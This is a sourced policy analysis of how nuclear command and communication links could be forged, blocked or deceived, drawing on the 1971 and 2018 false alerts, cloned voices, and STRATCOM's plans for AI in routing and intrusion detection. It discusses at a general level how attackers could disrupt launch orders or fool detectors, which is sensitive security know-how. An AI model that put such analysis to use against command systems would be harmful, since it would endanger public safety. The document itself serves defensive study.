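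Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, reached a plant with no internet connection, probably because an employee unwittingly carried it in. But its creators first had to spend a long time monitoring and mapping the plant. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, thinks the difficulty of gaining covert control over a nuclear command system "cannot be overstated". He writes that almost every cyber operation needs custom engineering for its target, and that hackers make mistakes. They also have to keep their access secret, because a defender who discovers it can repair the weakness.

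An insider authorized to handle genuine codes does not have to break in, and any message they send will pass every mathematical test. The two-person rule and split knowledge exist for this reason. Blair describes another safeguard in the Minuteman force. A single two-person crew can vote to launch its whole squadron of 50 missiles, but the vote takes effect only after a delay of at least thirty minutes, during which any other surviving crew can veto it. This protects against one disloyal or deceived crew, but not against a false order that all the crews believe.

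Procedures are the last of these weak points and sometimes the easiest to fix. If Blair's account is right, the Navy changed what crews had to do before acting on a message rather than waiting until the radio network was secure. That change also protects against weaknesses nobody has found yet, as long as the second source does not depend on the network the attacker has entered.

### What AI changes for an attacker

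By 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute and the developers of the strongest AI models had found in tests that these models could discover software flaws and carry out multi-step intrusions in simulated networks with little human help. Some of the simulations included attacks through a software supplier. The models were also improving quickly. With their help, a small group could attempt the custom engineering that Lindsay describes, which once needed a large team of specialists.

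The simulations are easier to attack than the order path in important ways. An evaluator gives the model a network it can reach and usually lets it try again after a failure. An attacker on a nuclear command system may have no connection to the target and no copy of its unusual equipment to practise on. A failed attempt might also lead the defenders to change the codes. If the model got in, it would still need a valid key or a way to interfere with the check.

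AI probably increases the danger most in the ordinary networks around the order path, such as those of contractors, software developers and maintenance staff. These networks use common commercial software, which AI models handle best, and a weakness there could later give an attacker a way into the isolated systems. General Robert Kehler, then head of STRATCOM, told the Senate in 2013 that parts of the legacy system were hard-wired from point to point, which made an outside attack very difficult. Moving SACCS to Internet Protocol will erode that advantage just as AI models are getting better at attacking modern networks.

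Defenders can use the same models, and they have the advantage that they can examine their own code before installing it. But they can be slow to fix the flaws they find, because each change to nuclear software needs testing and certification. An attacker may be able to use a newly discovered flaw within days.

Outsiders can't settle how exposed the system is today, and insiders may not know either. Harvey lists four views he often hears, ranging from confidence in old, isolated equipment to the belief that adversaries are probably already inside. The last is "We don't really know!" He adds that secrecy rules often prevent experts in cyberattack from sharing ideas with colleagues who work on defence, even when both have the highest clearances. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) recommends that the Pentagon adopt as doctrine the assumption that someone will inevitably compromise its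 nuclear communications. Planners who accept this would put more effort into detecting intrusions and operating through them.

### When a genuine order does not arrive

A hostile government has little reason to forge a launch order to its enemy's forces, since it might be the target. It has a much stronger reason to block a genuine order, because doing so might let it escape retaliation. Lindsay describes a Cold War programme called Canopy Wing, in which the United States combined electronic warfare with other methods to degrade Soviet control of nuclear and conventional forces. Warsaw Pact officials learned of it through espionage and said it "sent ice-cold shivers down our spines". A terrorist group that wanted a nuclear war might prefer forgery but would probably have fewer resources than a state.

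STRATCOM measures part of the risk of a lost order. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2020 instruction on nuclear testing that the Nautilus Institute, which Hayes directs, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The instruction requires the services to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid EAM and complete every action needed to commit a weapon within the time limit. The limit covers the time from transmission to the release of the weapon, including decoding, authentication and unlocking. A genuine order therefore counts as a failure if it arrives too late or if a crew spends too long checking it.

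However, STRATCOM leaves this estimate out when it calculates the probability that a weapon will reach its target, because it assumes that the crew already has a valid order. Suppose, for illustration, that a launched weapon has a 90 percent chance of reaching its target. If the order has a 95 percent chance of getting through and being carried out in time, the overall chance is 85.5 percent. If an attacker cuts the order's chance to 50 percent, the overall chance falls to 45 percent, but STRATCOM's calculation still gives 90 percent. Hayes argues that such figures may give commanders, and especially a president, false confidence.

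Peacetime records can't fill the gap. STRATCOM considers one radio link between its airborne command posts and the missile silos fully satisfactory if it works 99 percent of the time over a year, and unacceptable below 96 percent. Even at 99 percent, the link could be down for more than three days a year, and outages caused by an attacker would not be randomly timed. General John Hyten told Congress in 2019 that he had never lost contact with the nuclear forces in 27 months as head of STRATCOM. He also said he could not really explain why the system was so reliable.

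Stricter checks can help an attacker who wants to block an order. A receiver with a sound code will reject a message if even one character has changed. This is right, because the crew can't be sure what the original order was. But it means an attacker who could never forge a tag can still stop an order by damaging it, and the crew then has to wait for an undamaged copy.

Requiring a second source makes blocking even easier. Suppose each route has a 30 percent chance of failing in an attack, as in the previous section's example, and a forger has a 1 percent chance of getting a convincing false order onto any one route. If the routes are independent, the results are as follows.

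| Rule for accepting an order | Genuine order accepted | Forged order accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two routes | 91% | 2% |
| Both of two routes | 49% | 0.01% |
| Any one of five routes | 99.8% | 4.9% |
| Any two of five routes | 96.9% | 0.1% |

With two routes, requiring both makes forgery about 200 times less likely, but more than half of genuine orders fail because the attacker has to block only one route. With five routes and a rule that any two must agree, nearly all genuine orders get through, and forgery is still much harder than when a single message is enough. The routes must again be independent, and that now includes their keys, because one stolen key that worked on all five would defeat the requirement that two messages agree.

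The time available matters as much as the number of routes. A hidden submarine can usually wait for a second message, so the procedure Blair describes may hinder it little. A Minuteman crew under attack may have only minutes before its missiles are destroyed, and an attacker could block the order by delaying the confirmation that long. This would explain why the Air Force declined to adopt the Navy's rule, if Blair is right that it did. Minuteman missiles, which nobody can recall and which crews are under the most pressure to launch quickly, may then have the less demanding check on a false order.

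An attacker can also disable the weapon instead of tampering with the message, so that a crew receives a valid order but cannot carry it out. According to Blair, President Obama ordered investigators to look for similar weaknesses after the 2010 outage in Wyoming. Officials told Blair that one deficiency they found could have let hackers shut down the guidance systems of Minuteman missiles, which would have taken days or weeks to repair.

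Recent advances in AI probably help attackers block orders more than forge them. A forger has to get a valid code, put the message in the right form and pass every later check. Blocking an order requires only enough disruption at the right time, which an attacker might achieve on some links even with a model that makes frequent mistakes.

*Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* (2021) argues that limiting cyber risk may require the United States to give up some nuclear capabilities. The ability to launch land-based missiles before incoming warheads arrive is an obvious candidate. If Minuteman crews did not have to launch before the warheads arrived, they could wait for a second source too. But an enemy might then destroy many of the missiles in their silos, and the United States would have to rely more on its submarines and the radio links that reach them.

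## False messages with valid credentials: the alerts of 1971 and 2018, and cloned voices

A forger with a stolen key can send a false message that passes every mathematical check, and an honest operator can send one by accident. Operators of two American public warning systems did so in February 1971 and January 2018. Both false alerts carried valid credentials, though neither was a launch order or was addressed to nuclear forces.

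### February 1971: the wrong tape

The Emergency Broadcast System, which the United States ran from 1963 to 1997, was meant to let the president speak to the whole country within 10 minutes. To start it, the National Warning Center would send radio and television stations an "emergency action notification" by teletype. Despite the similar name, this was unrelated to an EAM. The centre was inside Cheyenne Mountain, where a faulty NORAD multiplexer would cause the false alerts of 1980. It sent the stations a test message every Saturday morning.

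At 9:33 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 20 February 1971, an operator ran the tape for a real emergency instead of the test tape. The two had been lying next to each other, according to the historian Hoffbeck (2020). The message said that the president had directed the notice and that stations must stop normal broadcasting at once. It also contained the code word "hatefulness", which matched the word stations had for confirming that a notice was real, according to the journalist Blakemore. Flawn Williams, who worked at a Chicago television station, describes the teletype bell ringing ten times and a message that "took our breath away" in a recollection published by the Goethe-Institut.

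The staff of the warning centre soon realised what had happened but could not find the code word for a cancellation. At 9:59 they sent a cancellation that repeated "hatefulness", the wrong code word. Blakemore counts six failed attempts. The code check, which had let the false notice through, delayed a valid cancellation until 10:13, 40 minutes after the notice, when the staff sent the correct word, "impish".

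By one estimate, only about a fifth of the stations that received the notice followed the procedure completely. Some staff guessed that it was a mistake because it came at the usual time for a test, and others could not find their instructions. Their failure to follow the procedure limited the harm that Saturday morning, but in a real attack at that hour, the same guess would have kept the president's warning off the air.

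President Richard Nixon ordered an investigation. According to Hoffbeck, the investigators told the centre to keep the live tape in a desk drawer five feet from the transmitter. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, suspended activation by code word. The trade magazine Broadcasting (1971) reported that the FCC allowed the news agencies AP and UPI, which relayed the notices, to verify emergency messages with government officials. This added about a minute, but the agencies could find out whether a message was intentional. The FCC restored automatic activation in December 1972.

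### January 2018: a drill in Hawaii

In January 2018, during a period of high tension between the United States and North Korea, Hawaii's emergency management agency was practising for a missile attack. On the morning of Saturday 13 January, a night-shift supervisor decided to test the incoming day shift without warning. Most of these times come from the FCC's first findings, presented in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018).

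| Hawaii time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:05 | The supervisor phones the day shift, posing as US Pacific Command, and plays a recorded message |
| 8:07 | A warning officer sends a live missile alert to phones, radio and television |
| 8:08 | The officer's own phone sounds, and the staff learn that the alert has reached the public |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels the alert, which stops further retransmission but tells nobody that it was false |
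| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on social media |
| 8:30 | The agency reaches the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) for advice, on its second attempt |
| 8:45 | The agency sends a correction to phones, radio and television |

The recording began and ended with the words "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it included the sentence "This is not a drill." The officer who sent the alert reported hearing that sentence but not the word "exercise". The other officers on duty understood that it was a drill. Wiley blamed the supervisor for departing from the agency's drill script. The state's own inquiry, *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), found that the supervisor had recorded a script from the agency's checklist manual. Oliveira recommended removing "This is not a drill" from the practice script, which suggests that the manual was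 also at fault.

In 2018, the officer chose the live alert from a drop-down menu that also listed the test alert. The software then showed the same confirmation prompt it used for a test. The officer clicked "yes", and nobody else had to approve the alert. Similarly, the live and test tapes had lain side by side in 1971.

The alert passed through a FEMA gateway that checks whether a message comes from an authorised agency and then delivers it. *FEMA’s Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (2018), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG), explains that 1,030 authorities could send alerts this way and that FEMA's staff could not tell whether an alert was a mistake. Hawaiian officials told the inspectors that the gateway had "worked flawlessly", which was technically true. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) testified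 for the FCC that phone companies and broadcasters also had no discretion to question an alert. Some stations did not relay this one because their equipment was not set to forward such messages automatically, and they were changing that setting.

The text on radio and television stated that US Pacific Command had detected a missile threat, which was false. The credentials showed only that Hawaii's agency had sent the text. Similarly, the code word in 1971 showed that the notice came from the warning centre, but not that the president had directed it.

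### Thirty-eight minutes

Hawaii's staff knew of the error almost at once but did not issue an official correction for 38 minutes. Oliveira attributed part of the delay to a mistaken belief that the agency had to consult FEMA first. Officials told DHS OIG that they knew they could act alone but wanted advice because the first alert had been so serious. Either way, consulting FEMA took up only a small part of the delay. About four minutes passed between the first call to FEMA and the second, and the people on the second call agreed on a message type within 45 seconds. Another 14 minutes passed after an official logged in to write the correction. The agency had no template for a false alarm, although its planners had already identified the need for an all-clear message.

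Gissing and Avci (2018) estimate in *The Hawaii nuclear alert* that a real missile would have struck within 12 to 15 minutes, so anyone who believed the alert had to act quickly. They analysed media interviews with 207 people who had received the warning and found that 136 had taken some protective action, such as sheltering or calling relatives. They estimated that 64 might not have tried to check the alert. Thirty-six said they had trusted it because of the tensions with North Korea. A false message is easier to believe when it fits what people already fear, and this would also apply to officials in a crisis.

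People who did check the warning mostly looked at social media or websites, or listened for sirens. Only three reported calling the authorities. Four dismissed the warning because the sirens were silent. They were checking it against an independent source, much as the officers at SAC had compared NORAD's numbers with the direct sensor data in 1980. Journalists chose the interviewees, so the paper's counts do not represent Hawaii's population, and the paper was not peer reviewed.

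*'Death was not in the agenda for the day'* (DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues, 2019) found that people looked for more information and watched what others did. The University of Georgia's *Don’t panic* summarises this result as something other than panic, whereas McGinnis spoke of "widespread panic". In Gissing and Avci's counts, 51 people described themselves as fearful and 21 as panicked, which fits the calmer description.

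### A slip and a sincere mistake

The operator in 1971 did not mean to send a real notice. A colleague asking "Did you intend this?" would have stopped it, so the FCC's temporary procedure made sense. In Hawaii, the officer apparently meant to send a real alert. Wiley could not fully judge that claim because the officer had refused to speak to the FCC, but the agency's final report accepted it. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error* quotes the conclusion that the employee "believed that the missile threat was real".

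The right repair depends on which mistake the officer made. Oliveira recommended a clearer prompt that would name the real-world missile alert the officer was about to send. This would stop someone who had picked the wrong menu line, but not someone who thought a missile was coming and would click "yes" again.

Approval by a second person can catch both errors. McGinnis argued that it would have prevented the Hawaii alert because only one employee misunderstood the drill. The state has since required two officers to validate every alert and test. But a second person is a safeguard only if they reach their own view. All the officers in Hawaii heard the same recording over a speakerphone, and if it had left out the word "exercise", they might all have agreed to warn the public.

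A launch order raises the same problem, because a crew's code check would also pass a mistaken EAM from a genuine command post, including one based on a false report. People in Hawaii could look for other evidence, and by 8:19 Tulsi Gabbard, a member of Congress, had tweeted that the alarm was false, as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Researchers surveying public on social media use during false missile alert* reports. A crew in an underground control centre has little such evidence, so people have to check whether an order is right before the command post attaches the codes.

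The two cases also suggest a small role for software. A program with access to the drill schedule could have warned the sender in 1971 or 2018 that a live alert was about to go out during a test. A fixed rule would be enough. Letting the program block the message would repeat the guess some stations made in 1971, and an attacker who knew the schedule could exploit the blocking.

### Cloned voices and the formal procedure

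The events in Hawaii began when a supervisor played a recording over the phone in which a voice falsely claimed to speak for the military's Pacific Command. The officer later said they had not recognised the caller. The checklist that Oliveira reproduces had no step telling staff to call the command back or ask for a code before they sent the alert.

AI adds the ability to imitate a particular person. According to Baig's *Deepfakes and nuclear weapons*, someone imitated Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice in 2025 to try to get his counterparts to share information. Baig asks what might happen if impostors targeted officials with access to nuclear controls. The Rubio case is good evidence that impostors now attempt this against very senior people. It is weaker evidence about the order path, because the secretary of state does not transmit launch orders and the impostor did not have to get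 past a nuclear code check.

The president's code, described in the first section, is the main defence against a cloned voice. A program trained on speeches can copy how a president sounds, but the speeches do not contain the code. If the officer asks for an entry that the caller could not have predicted, a recording of an earlier exchange also fails. Public sources do not establish exactly how this exchange works.

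Using known circuits also helps. If officers accept an order only over a dedicated line, or hang up and call back on a number they already have, an impostor has to get into the network as well as imitate the voice. This defence is weaker when the president is travelling or an attack has cut the usual links.

Other people on the conference can ask questions and may know the president well enough to notice something odd. But they all hear the same audio, so their judgments about whether the voice is real are not independent. The conference gives much better protection if some participants are in the room with the president or can reach the military aide by another line.

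If a president had lost the code card, as Bill Clinton reportedly did, officers might once have been tempted to rely on a familiar voice, but cloning makes that unsafe. It could also weaken the "always" half of the always/never requirement, since an officer who knows how good the imitations are may hesitate over a genuine order. A code that quickly establishes whether an order is genuine helps with both problems.

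None of this protects an adviser who is given false information in a mobile phone call or voice message from someone who sounds like a foreign minister. The adviser may then repeat it on the secure conference, where every identity check would correctly confirm who the adviser is.

### Misleading a leader before the order

Dumbacher (2025) argues in the *Foreign Affairs* article *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* that a fake could do harm before anyone issues an order. When American sensors report a possible attack, officials try to confirm it with classified and public sources, which may include satellite data on military sites, recent statements by foreign leaders, social media and foreign news. Officers and political appointees then decide what to pass upward and how to present it. A fake video or recording could enter at any of these points, or reach the president directly on a phone.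 Dumbacher notes that President Donald Trump and many of his close advisers sometimes repost deepfakes, by which she means convincingly altered video, images or audio.

Her examples are a leader who mistakes a Russian missile test for the start of an attack, or a Chinese live-fire exercise for an attack on American allies. In both, the fake misrepresents a real event. This is more plausible than a fake that invents a war, because sensor data would partly support it.

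Fake messages from national leaders have circulated before, though without nuclear consequences. A few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a widely shared video appeared to show President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons. In 2023 another fake convinced some people that Vladimir Putin had announced a full mobilisation. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), Polina Sinovets argues that Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation in October 2022, in a campaign about a "dirty bomb", an explosive that scatters radioactive material. The same issue sets out three hypothetical scenarios in which AI contaminates intelligence or confuses signals between nuclear states.

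Dumbacher writes that deceiving a president for even a few minutes "could spell disaster". The president's sole authority to order a launch supports that concern, but the claim gives too little weight to the other evidence a president would normally hear. A fake video would not make missiles appear on radar, and officers at a warning conference would report that two kinds of sensor had detected nothing. The danger is greater in a crisis that develops over days, when a president is considering first use, because that decision does not depend on detecting an enemy launch. A fake could then shape what everyone believes about an adversary's intentions, and sensors could not check those beliefs.

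Separating trusted from untrusted information is also difficult. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that many networks and sensors outside NC3 feed into it or could connect to it. Dumbacher wants participants in critical conference calls to consider only verified and unaltered data. Applied strictly, her rule would exclude a fake, but it might also exclude a genuine eyewitness video showing that a warning was false.

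### What a fake-detector can add

One possible remedy is software that looks for signs of a synthetic voice or image. Its usefulness depends on how many fakes it misses, how many genuine recordings it wrongly flags, and how common fakes are in the material it examines.

Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine recordings. If officials run 100,000 recordings through it and 100 are fake, it flags 95 fakes and 4,995 genuine recordings, so fewer than 2 percent of its alarms are correct. Staff who see this every day will learn to ignore the alarms. Now suppose an adversary floods the news with fakes during a crisis, so that half of all recordings are fake. The detector's alarms are now correct 95 percent of the time, but 5 percent of the recordings it passes are fake. Officials would not know which situation they were in, because they would have to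 identify the fakes before they could count them.

Error rates measured in the laboratory may also be lower than those in real use. Detectors tend to do worse on fakes from programs missing from their training data. An adversary with a copy of the detector can keep adjusting a fake until it passes, and a government preparing one important recording could make many attempts.

A message code stops far more forgeries than a detector does. With the best code in the previous section's example, a forger had about one chance in a million per attempt. With a detector that misses 5 percent of fakes, the forger's chance is roughly 50,000 times as high. A detector is therefore a poor substitute for a code when the sender and receiver can share a secret beforehand, as a president and a command post can. It is more useful for material from strangers, such as a video posted from a war zone, where no code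 exists.

Even a perfect detector of fakes would not establish that a message is true. It would have passed the false Hawaii alert, which was an authentic message from the right agency. It would also pass a real video of missile launchers with the wrong date attached, or a real recording of a leader lying.

Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, favours institutional backstops over digital ones. Dumbacher proposes several institutional measures. Intelligence agencies would track where material came from and tell policymakers when a machine had generated or altered it, as the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already does in its reports. Analysts and advisers would learn to be more suspicious of unverified content. Nuclear states would improve their crisis communication channels, so that a leader who saw an alarming video could ask the other side about it over a line both governments trusted.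 The other side might lie, but its answer would come from a known source.

Dumbacher also suggests that a president should have to confer with congressional leaders before a nuclear first strike, or wait while intelligence officers validate the information behind the decision. Waiting carries little risk when no attack is under way, which is also when a fake could do the most harm without sensors to contradict it. If missiles appear to be in flight, a long check could leave no time to launch before they land. She would accept that because the United States could still retaliate afterwards.

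## US Strategic Command's plans for AI in the communication links

A fake-detector would examine material that reaches officials from outside the command system. STRATCOM also wants AI inside that system, including in the links that carry orders. Its commanders have described their aims in public since 2024 but have announced few projects. No public source shows a machine-learning program choosing the route of a launch order today.

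### What commanders have asked for

General Anthony Cotton, who headed STRATCOM until late 2025, spoke mostly about using AI for planning and decisions. In *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, Trevithick (2025) quotes him as saying in October 2024 that the command was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools". A month later Cotton said he would like to offer a president options within minutes instead of a couple of hours, a task for planning software. He also wanted AI to speed up work on intelligence and the status of his forces.

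Cotton's written statement to the Senate in March 2025 came closer to discussing AI in the order path. He saw opportunities to bring machine learning into the "nuclear systems architecture" through digital engineering, in which engineers design and test equipment using shared computer models. He also said STRATCOM needed data scientists who could work at several levels of classification, which suggests that much of the work had yet to begin. Mishra and Reiner contrast his statement with the Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy, which did not mention AI directly, and conclude that integration is gaining momentum.

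That same month, Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command made the most specific public proposal for the communication links. He wanted AI to find the "fastest and most secure pathway" for a message from the decision maker to the forces. He thought a human operator could not tell which of many signals an enemy had compromised. On the same panel, Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using AI to predict maintenance needs and look for trends in cybersecurity data.

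Neuman insisted on keeping a human in the loop because corrupted data could make the program's output wrong without anyone being able to tell. He said this person would make sure the transmitted data was "exactly right", which an operator can do by comparing the message with the original order. But if choosing a route is too hard for a person, as Neuman argued, the operator can't check the program's choice of route, so human review would protect the order's content more than its delivery.

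Admiral Richard Correll, who took command of STRATCOM in December 2025, has put more emphasis on cyberattack. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on 26 March 2026, he called it the "number one threat vector" to NC3. He said the military needed to detect when a sophisticated intruder was changing a network's traffic patterns, and then send the right experts. Machine learning could help with this, though Correll did not mention it in that answer. In August he told STRATCOM's annual symposium that the Pentagon was integrating AI and autonomous systems while modernising NC3, according to Salem's trade-press report *STRATCOM*.

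Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who had written about AI and nuclear stability in 2024, told War on the Rocks in June 2026 that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They said nuclear uses were still progressing, citing AI for NC3 cybersecurity. Their account fits Correll's emphasis, though outside analysts may not see classified programmes.

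### Projects and systems in service

STRATCOM can't buy the software its commander wants by itself, so his plans become programmes only when an armed service or agency pays for them. Its NC3 Enterprise Center sets requirements and engineering standards, while the services and support agencies provide the equipment. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, written answers from before his confirmation, Correll opposed giving the centre even a limited power to acquire systems. If STRATCOM and a service disagree about a system, the dispute can go to a senior council and then to the deputy secretary of defense.

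On 4 March 2026 the centre invited companies, universities and other research groups to join an NC3 Innovation Alliance. The notice, U.S. Strategic Command's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA) Opportunity* (2026), offers a type of contract for joint research between a federal body and outside partners. Defense Daily's *STRATCOM Wants Innovation Alliance To Advance NC3 Technologies* adds that the arrangement is meant for many partners at once. According to one participant in Nebraska Defense Research Corporation's *A new collaboration for innovation* (2026), the research topics include AI for command and communications, cyber sensing, software assurance and advanced networking. Under American law, the government can contribute staff, equipment and facilities to such an agreement but can't pay the outside partner, so the alliance is evidence of research interest but not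 of a funded purchase.

STRATCOM also looks for new technology through REACH, a facility associated with the University of Nebraska. Correll told senators that the command uses it to bring in smaller companies and look at technology for NC3 and for the use of radio frequencies.

STRATCOM is developing software in-house that is the closest thing to an announced AI project for radio links. Correll wrote that operators lacked a full picture of the electromagnetic environment, partly because of barriers between institutions. The software, which he called "automated and AI-ready", should close some of the gaps. "AI-ready" suggests that engineers are preparing it to accept AI, and it may not contain any yet. The software also serves military use of the radio spectrum in general, so better nuclear links would be only one possible result.

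Cybersecurity has clearer funding. Correll said that money Congress had set aside for NC3 cybersecurity helped produce "tremendous strides" over two years, but he did not say how much of it paid for AI. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's shared communications, helps monitor the NC3 networks. The public record does not show how much of that monitoring uses machine learning.

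The systems already in service are mostly outside the order path. Sylvia Mishra said in a July 2025 interview that sensors feeding NC3 use AI to identify and track possible threats, and that AI also helps find anomalies in intelligence. The military has launched a radio-spectrum planning application called Electromagnetic Battle Management-Joint, but Correll did not describe it as AI. The Air Force also wants a single AI interface to Minuteman III maintenance data, which is now spread across about 60 disconnected systems, according to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI*. That interface would help keep the missiles working but would not carry or check an order.

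### Choosing a route when links fail

Suppose a command post has several radio links to an aircraft. Its radios measure the signal strength, error rate and delay on each link. Software uses these measurements to estimate how likely a message is to get through on each link and frequency. It picks the best option, sends the message and waits for an acknowledgement. It uses the result to update its estimate for the next attempt.

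Radios already do much of this work using fixed rules. High-frequency radio reaches beyond the horizon by bouncing off the upper atmosphere, and the frequencies that work change with the hour, the season and solar activity. Since the 1980s, some military radios have automatically sent test signals on a list of frequencies, scored the results and chosen the best frequency. A digital version of high-frequency radio can also work without machine learning. Air Force Global Strike Command is exploring one for the Sentinel missile, possibly for use between 2031 and 2033, according to Defense Daily's *Air Force Explores Digital HF For Sentinel*.

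A learned program might do better when the interference follows a pattern that designers did not anticipate. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and adjusts its estimates according to the results. A simple version uses this rule:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate)

The result is 1 if the message gets through and 0 if it fails, and α controls how quickly the estimate changes. Suppose the program estimates a 90 percent chance of success for a satellite link and 60 percent for a radio link, with α set at 0.1. If a jammer then blocks the satellite link, the estimate for that link falls to 81 percent after one failure, then to 73, 66 and 59. The program switches to radio only after four failed attempts. With α at 0.5, it would switch after one failure, but a single burst of noise could also make it switch away from a good link. A neural network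 can combine many more measurements, but its designers still have to choose between reacting quickly and ignoring noise.

On some nuclear links, such a program would have no results to learn from. A submerged missile submarine normally listens without transmitting, because a reply could reveal its position. The sender can check the broadcast with receivers on shore, but conditions there may differ from those at the submarine.

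Launch orders also need less help with routing than Neuman's proposal implies. The command centre already sends the same short message over several links at once, so it doesn't have to predict which link will be fastest. A program that sent the order over only one link would lose the protection of the others. Learned routing is better suited to conference calls, force reports and new plans, which are too long to send over every link. It could also help choose the frequency within one link, while the other links carry their own copies of the order.

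A link's security is harder to estimate than its speed. The program can measure a delay, but a link that an intruder controls may work perfectly until the intruder blocks it. The program would need warnings from a separate intrusion detector, and that detector's mistakes would carry over into the program's estimates.

An enemy can also learn from the program's behaviour. Erpek, Sagduyu and Shi simulated this in *Deep Learning for Launching and Mitigating Wireless Jamming Attacks* (2019). Their transmitter used a trained classifier to judge when a radio channel was free. A jammer listened for acknowledgements and trained its own neural network to predict which transmissions would succeed. It cut the transmitter's successful packets from about 0.77 per time slot to about 0.05, while random jamming only halved them. The transmitter recovered part of the loss by deliberately making some wrong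 decisions, which spoiled the jammer's training data.

This was a computer simulation of a simple radio channel, so the figures do not predict how a military link would perform. They show that a predictable choice of when or where to transmit can help a jammer, whether the choice comes from a neural network or a fixed rule. Many military radios avoid this by changing frequency in a pattern that depends on a secret key. A learned program could choose the set of usable frequencies, while the key determines the order in which the radio uses them.

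The Pentagon would struggle to test such a program realistically. Correll wrote that the department lacked adequate simulation for electronic warfare, and that the few ranges able to host advanced tests often had to stop them because of unintended interference.

### Finding an intruder on the network

An intrusion detector usually works from records of which computers exchanged data, when, how much and by what method. During a training period, it learns what normal traffic looks like. It then scores new traffic by how unusual it is and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Analysts investigate the alarm and decide whether to isolate a machine. Another kind of detector learns from labelled examples of known attacks and looks for similar traffic.

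The first method should suit nuclear networks better than office networks, because nuclear networks have a limited number of authorised machines and many of their messages follow fixed formats. A fixed rule can raise an alarm whenever an unlisted computer appears or a known one uses a forbidden connection. Machine learning would add most against an intruder who uses only permitted connections but slightly changes the timing or volume of traffic, which is close to what Correll described to senators.

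If an intruder is already inside the network during training, the detector may learn the intruder's traffic as normal. Harvey reported that some specialists think adversaries are already inside American NC3, so engineers can't assume that recorded traffic is clean. In a crisis, the detector is likely to make the opposite mistake and flag legitimate traffic as suspicious, because staff send more messages, move to backup sites and use links that are silent on ordinary days.

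Classifiers trained to detect attacks on one network can perform badly on another. Cantone, Marrocco and Bria (2024) trained four kinds of classifier on four public datasets of network traffic with labelled attacks. The classifiers were nearly perfect when tested on traffic from the same dataset as their training data, but on other datasets their accuracy mostly fell to about the level of random guessing, except for a few kinds of attack. They had apparently learned features specific to each dataset.

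The result applies most directly to a detector that a supplier trains elsewhere and installs on a nuclear network. STRATCOM could reduce the problem by training on its own traffic, but it has few examples of serious attacks on these networks for training or testing. The problem would return when it replaces old equipment, because moving SACCS to Internet Protocol will change what normal traffic looks like. Attackers may also make detection harder by using AI to vary their methods.

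A false alarm need not endanger an order if the detector reads only a copy of the traffic, because the original message continues while analysts investigate. The risk grows if the detector can disconnect a machine by itself, because an attacker could then try to cut the link by provoking an alarm.

### Recognising a transmitter by its signal

Two radios of the same model transmit slightly differently because small differences in their parts shift the frequency, distort the shape of the signal or change its timing. A receiver can record the signal as a series of numbers, and a neural network can learn which patterns belong to which radio. When a new signal arrives, the network returns the most likely match among the radios whose patterns it has learned, or reports that the signal matches none of them.

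In principle, recognizing a transmitter by its signal could give a command post or crew evidence that a message came from a known radio, in addition to the valid code showing that the sender had the key. This might help detect a forger who had a stolen key but the wrong radio. STRATCOM has not publicly proposed this check for launch orders. It is more likely to use such a tool in its software for mapping the radio spectrum, because that work includes identifying nearby transmitters.

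The radio channel changes the signal, which makes recognizing a radio by its signal much less reliable. Al-Shawabka and colleagues (2020), in *Exposing the Fingerprint*, recorded 20 radios with identical circuitry over several days, using cable connections, a chamber that absorbs radio reflections and an ordinary indoor setting. Changes in the wireless channel cut the accuracy of their neural networks from 85 percent to 9 percent. Random guessing would be right 5 percent of the time. Correcting for the channel before classification recovered some accuracy, but not enough to make the method dependable.

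A nuclear attack would change the radio channel far more than a few days in a building did. High-altitude explosions can disturb the atmosphere that radio signals pass through, and a backup aircraft may transmit from a location that isn't in the training data. Technicians may also have replaced the part that gave a transmitter its recognisable pattern. Any of these changes could make a genuine order look suspicious when the "always" half of the always/never requirement matters most.

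Relays also make transmitter recognition less useful. If a satellite decodes a message and transmits it again, the receiver detects the imperfections of the satellite's transmitter, not those of the radio on the ground. Transmitter recognition could then help to identify a false satellite, but not a false command post that used the real one. Anyone within range can also record a transmitter's imperfections, so a capable forger might copy them, and operators can't change them every day as they can a secret key.

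### Why most alarms would be false

All these detectors would look for events that almost never happen, so false alarms would be an even bigger problem than they are for fake-detectors. Suppose a detector examines 100 messages a day and raises a false alarm on one genuine message in 100,000, which would be extraordinarily good by the standards of the experiments above. It would still average one false alarm every 1,000 days, or about 2.7 years.

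Suppose that one forged message a century gets past the code check, and that the detector catches 90 percent of such forgeries. In 100 years it would examine about 3.65 million genuine messages and raise about 37 false alarms, along with an average of 0.9 correct alarms. Only about 2.4 percent of its alarms would therefore be correct. The table shows how this share depends on the false-alarm rate.

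| Genuine messages that trigger an alarm | Average time between false alarms | Share of alarms that are real forgeries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 days | 0.02% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.7 years | 2.4% |
| 1 in 10 million | 274 years | 71% |

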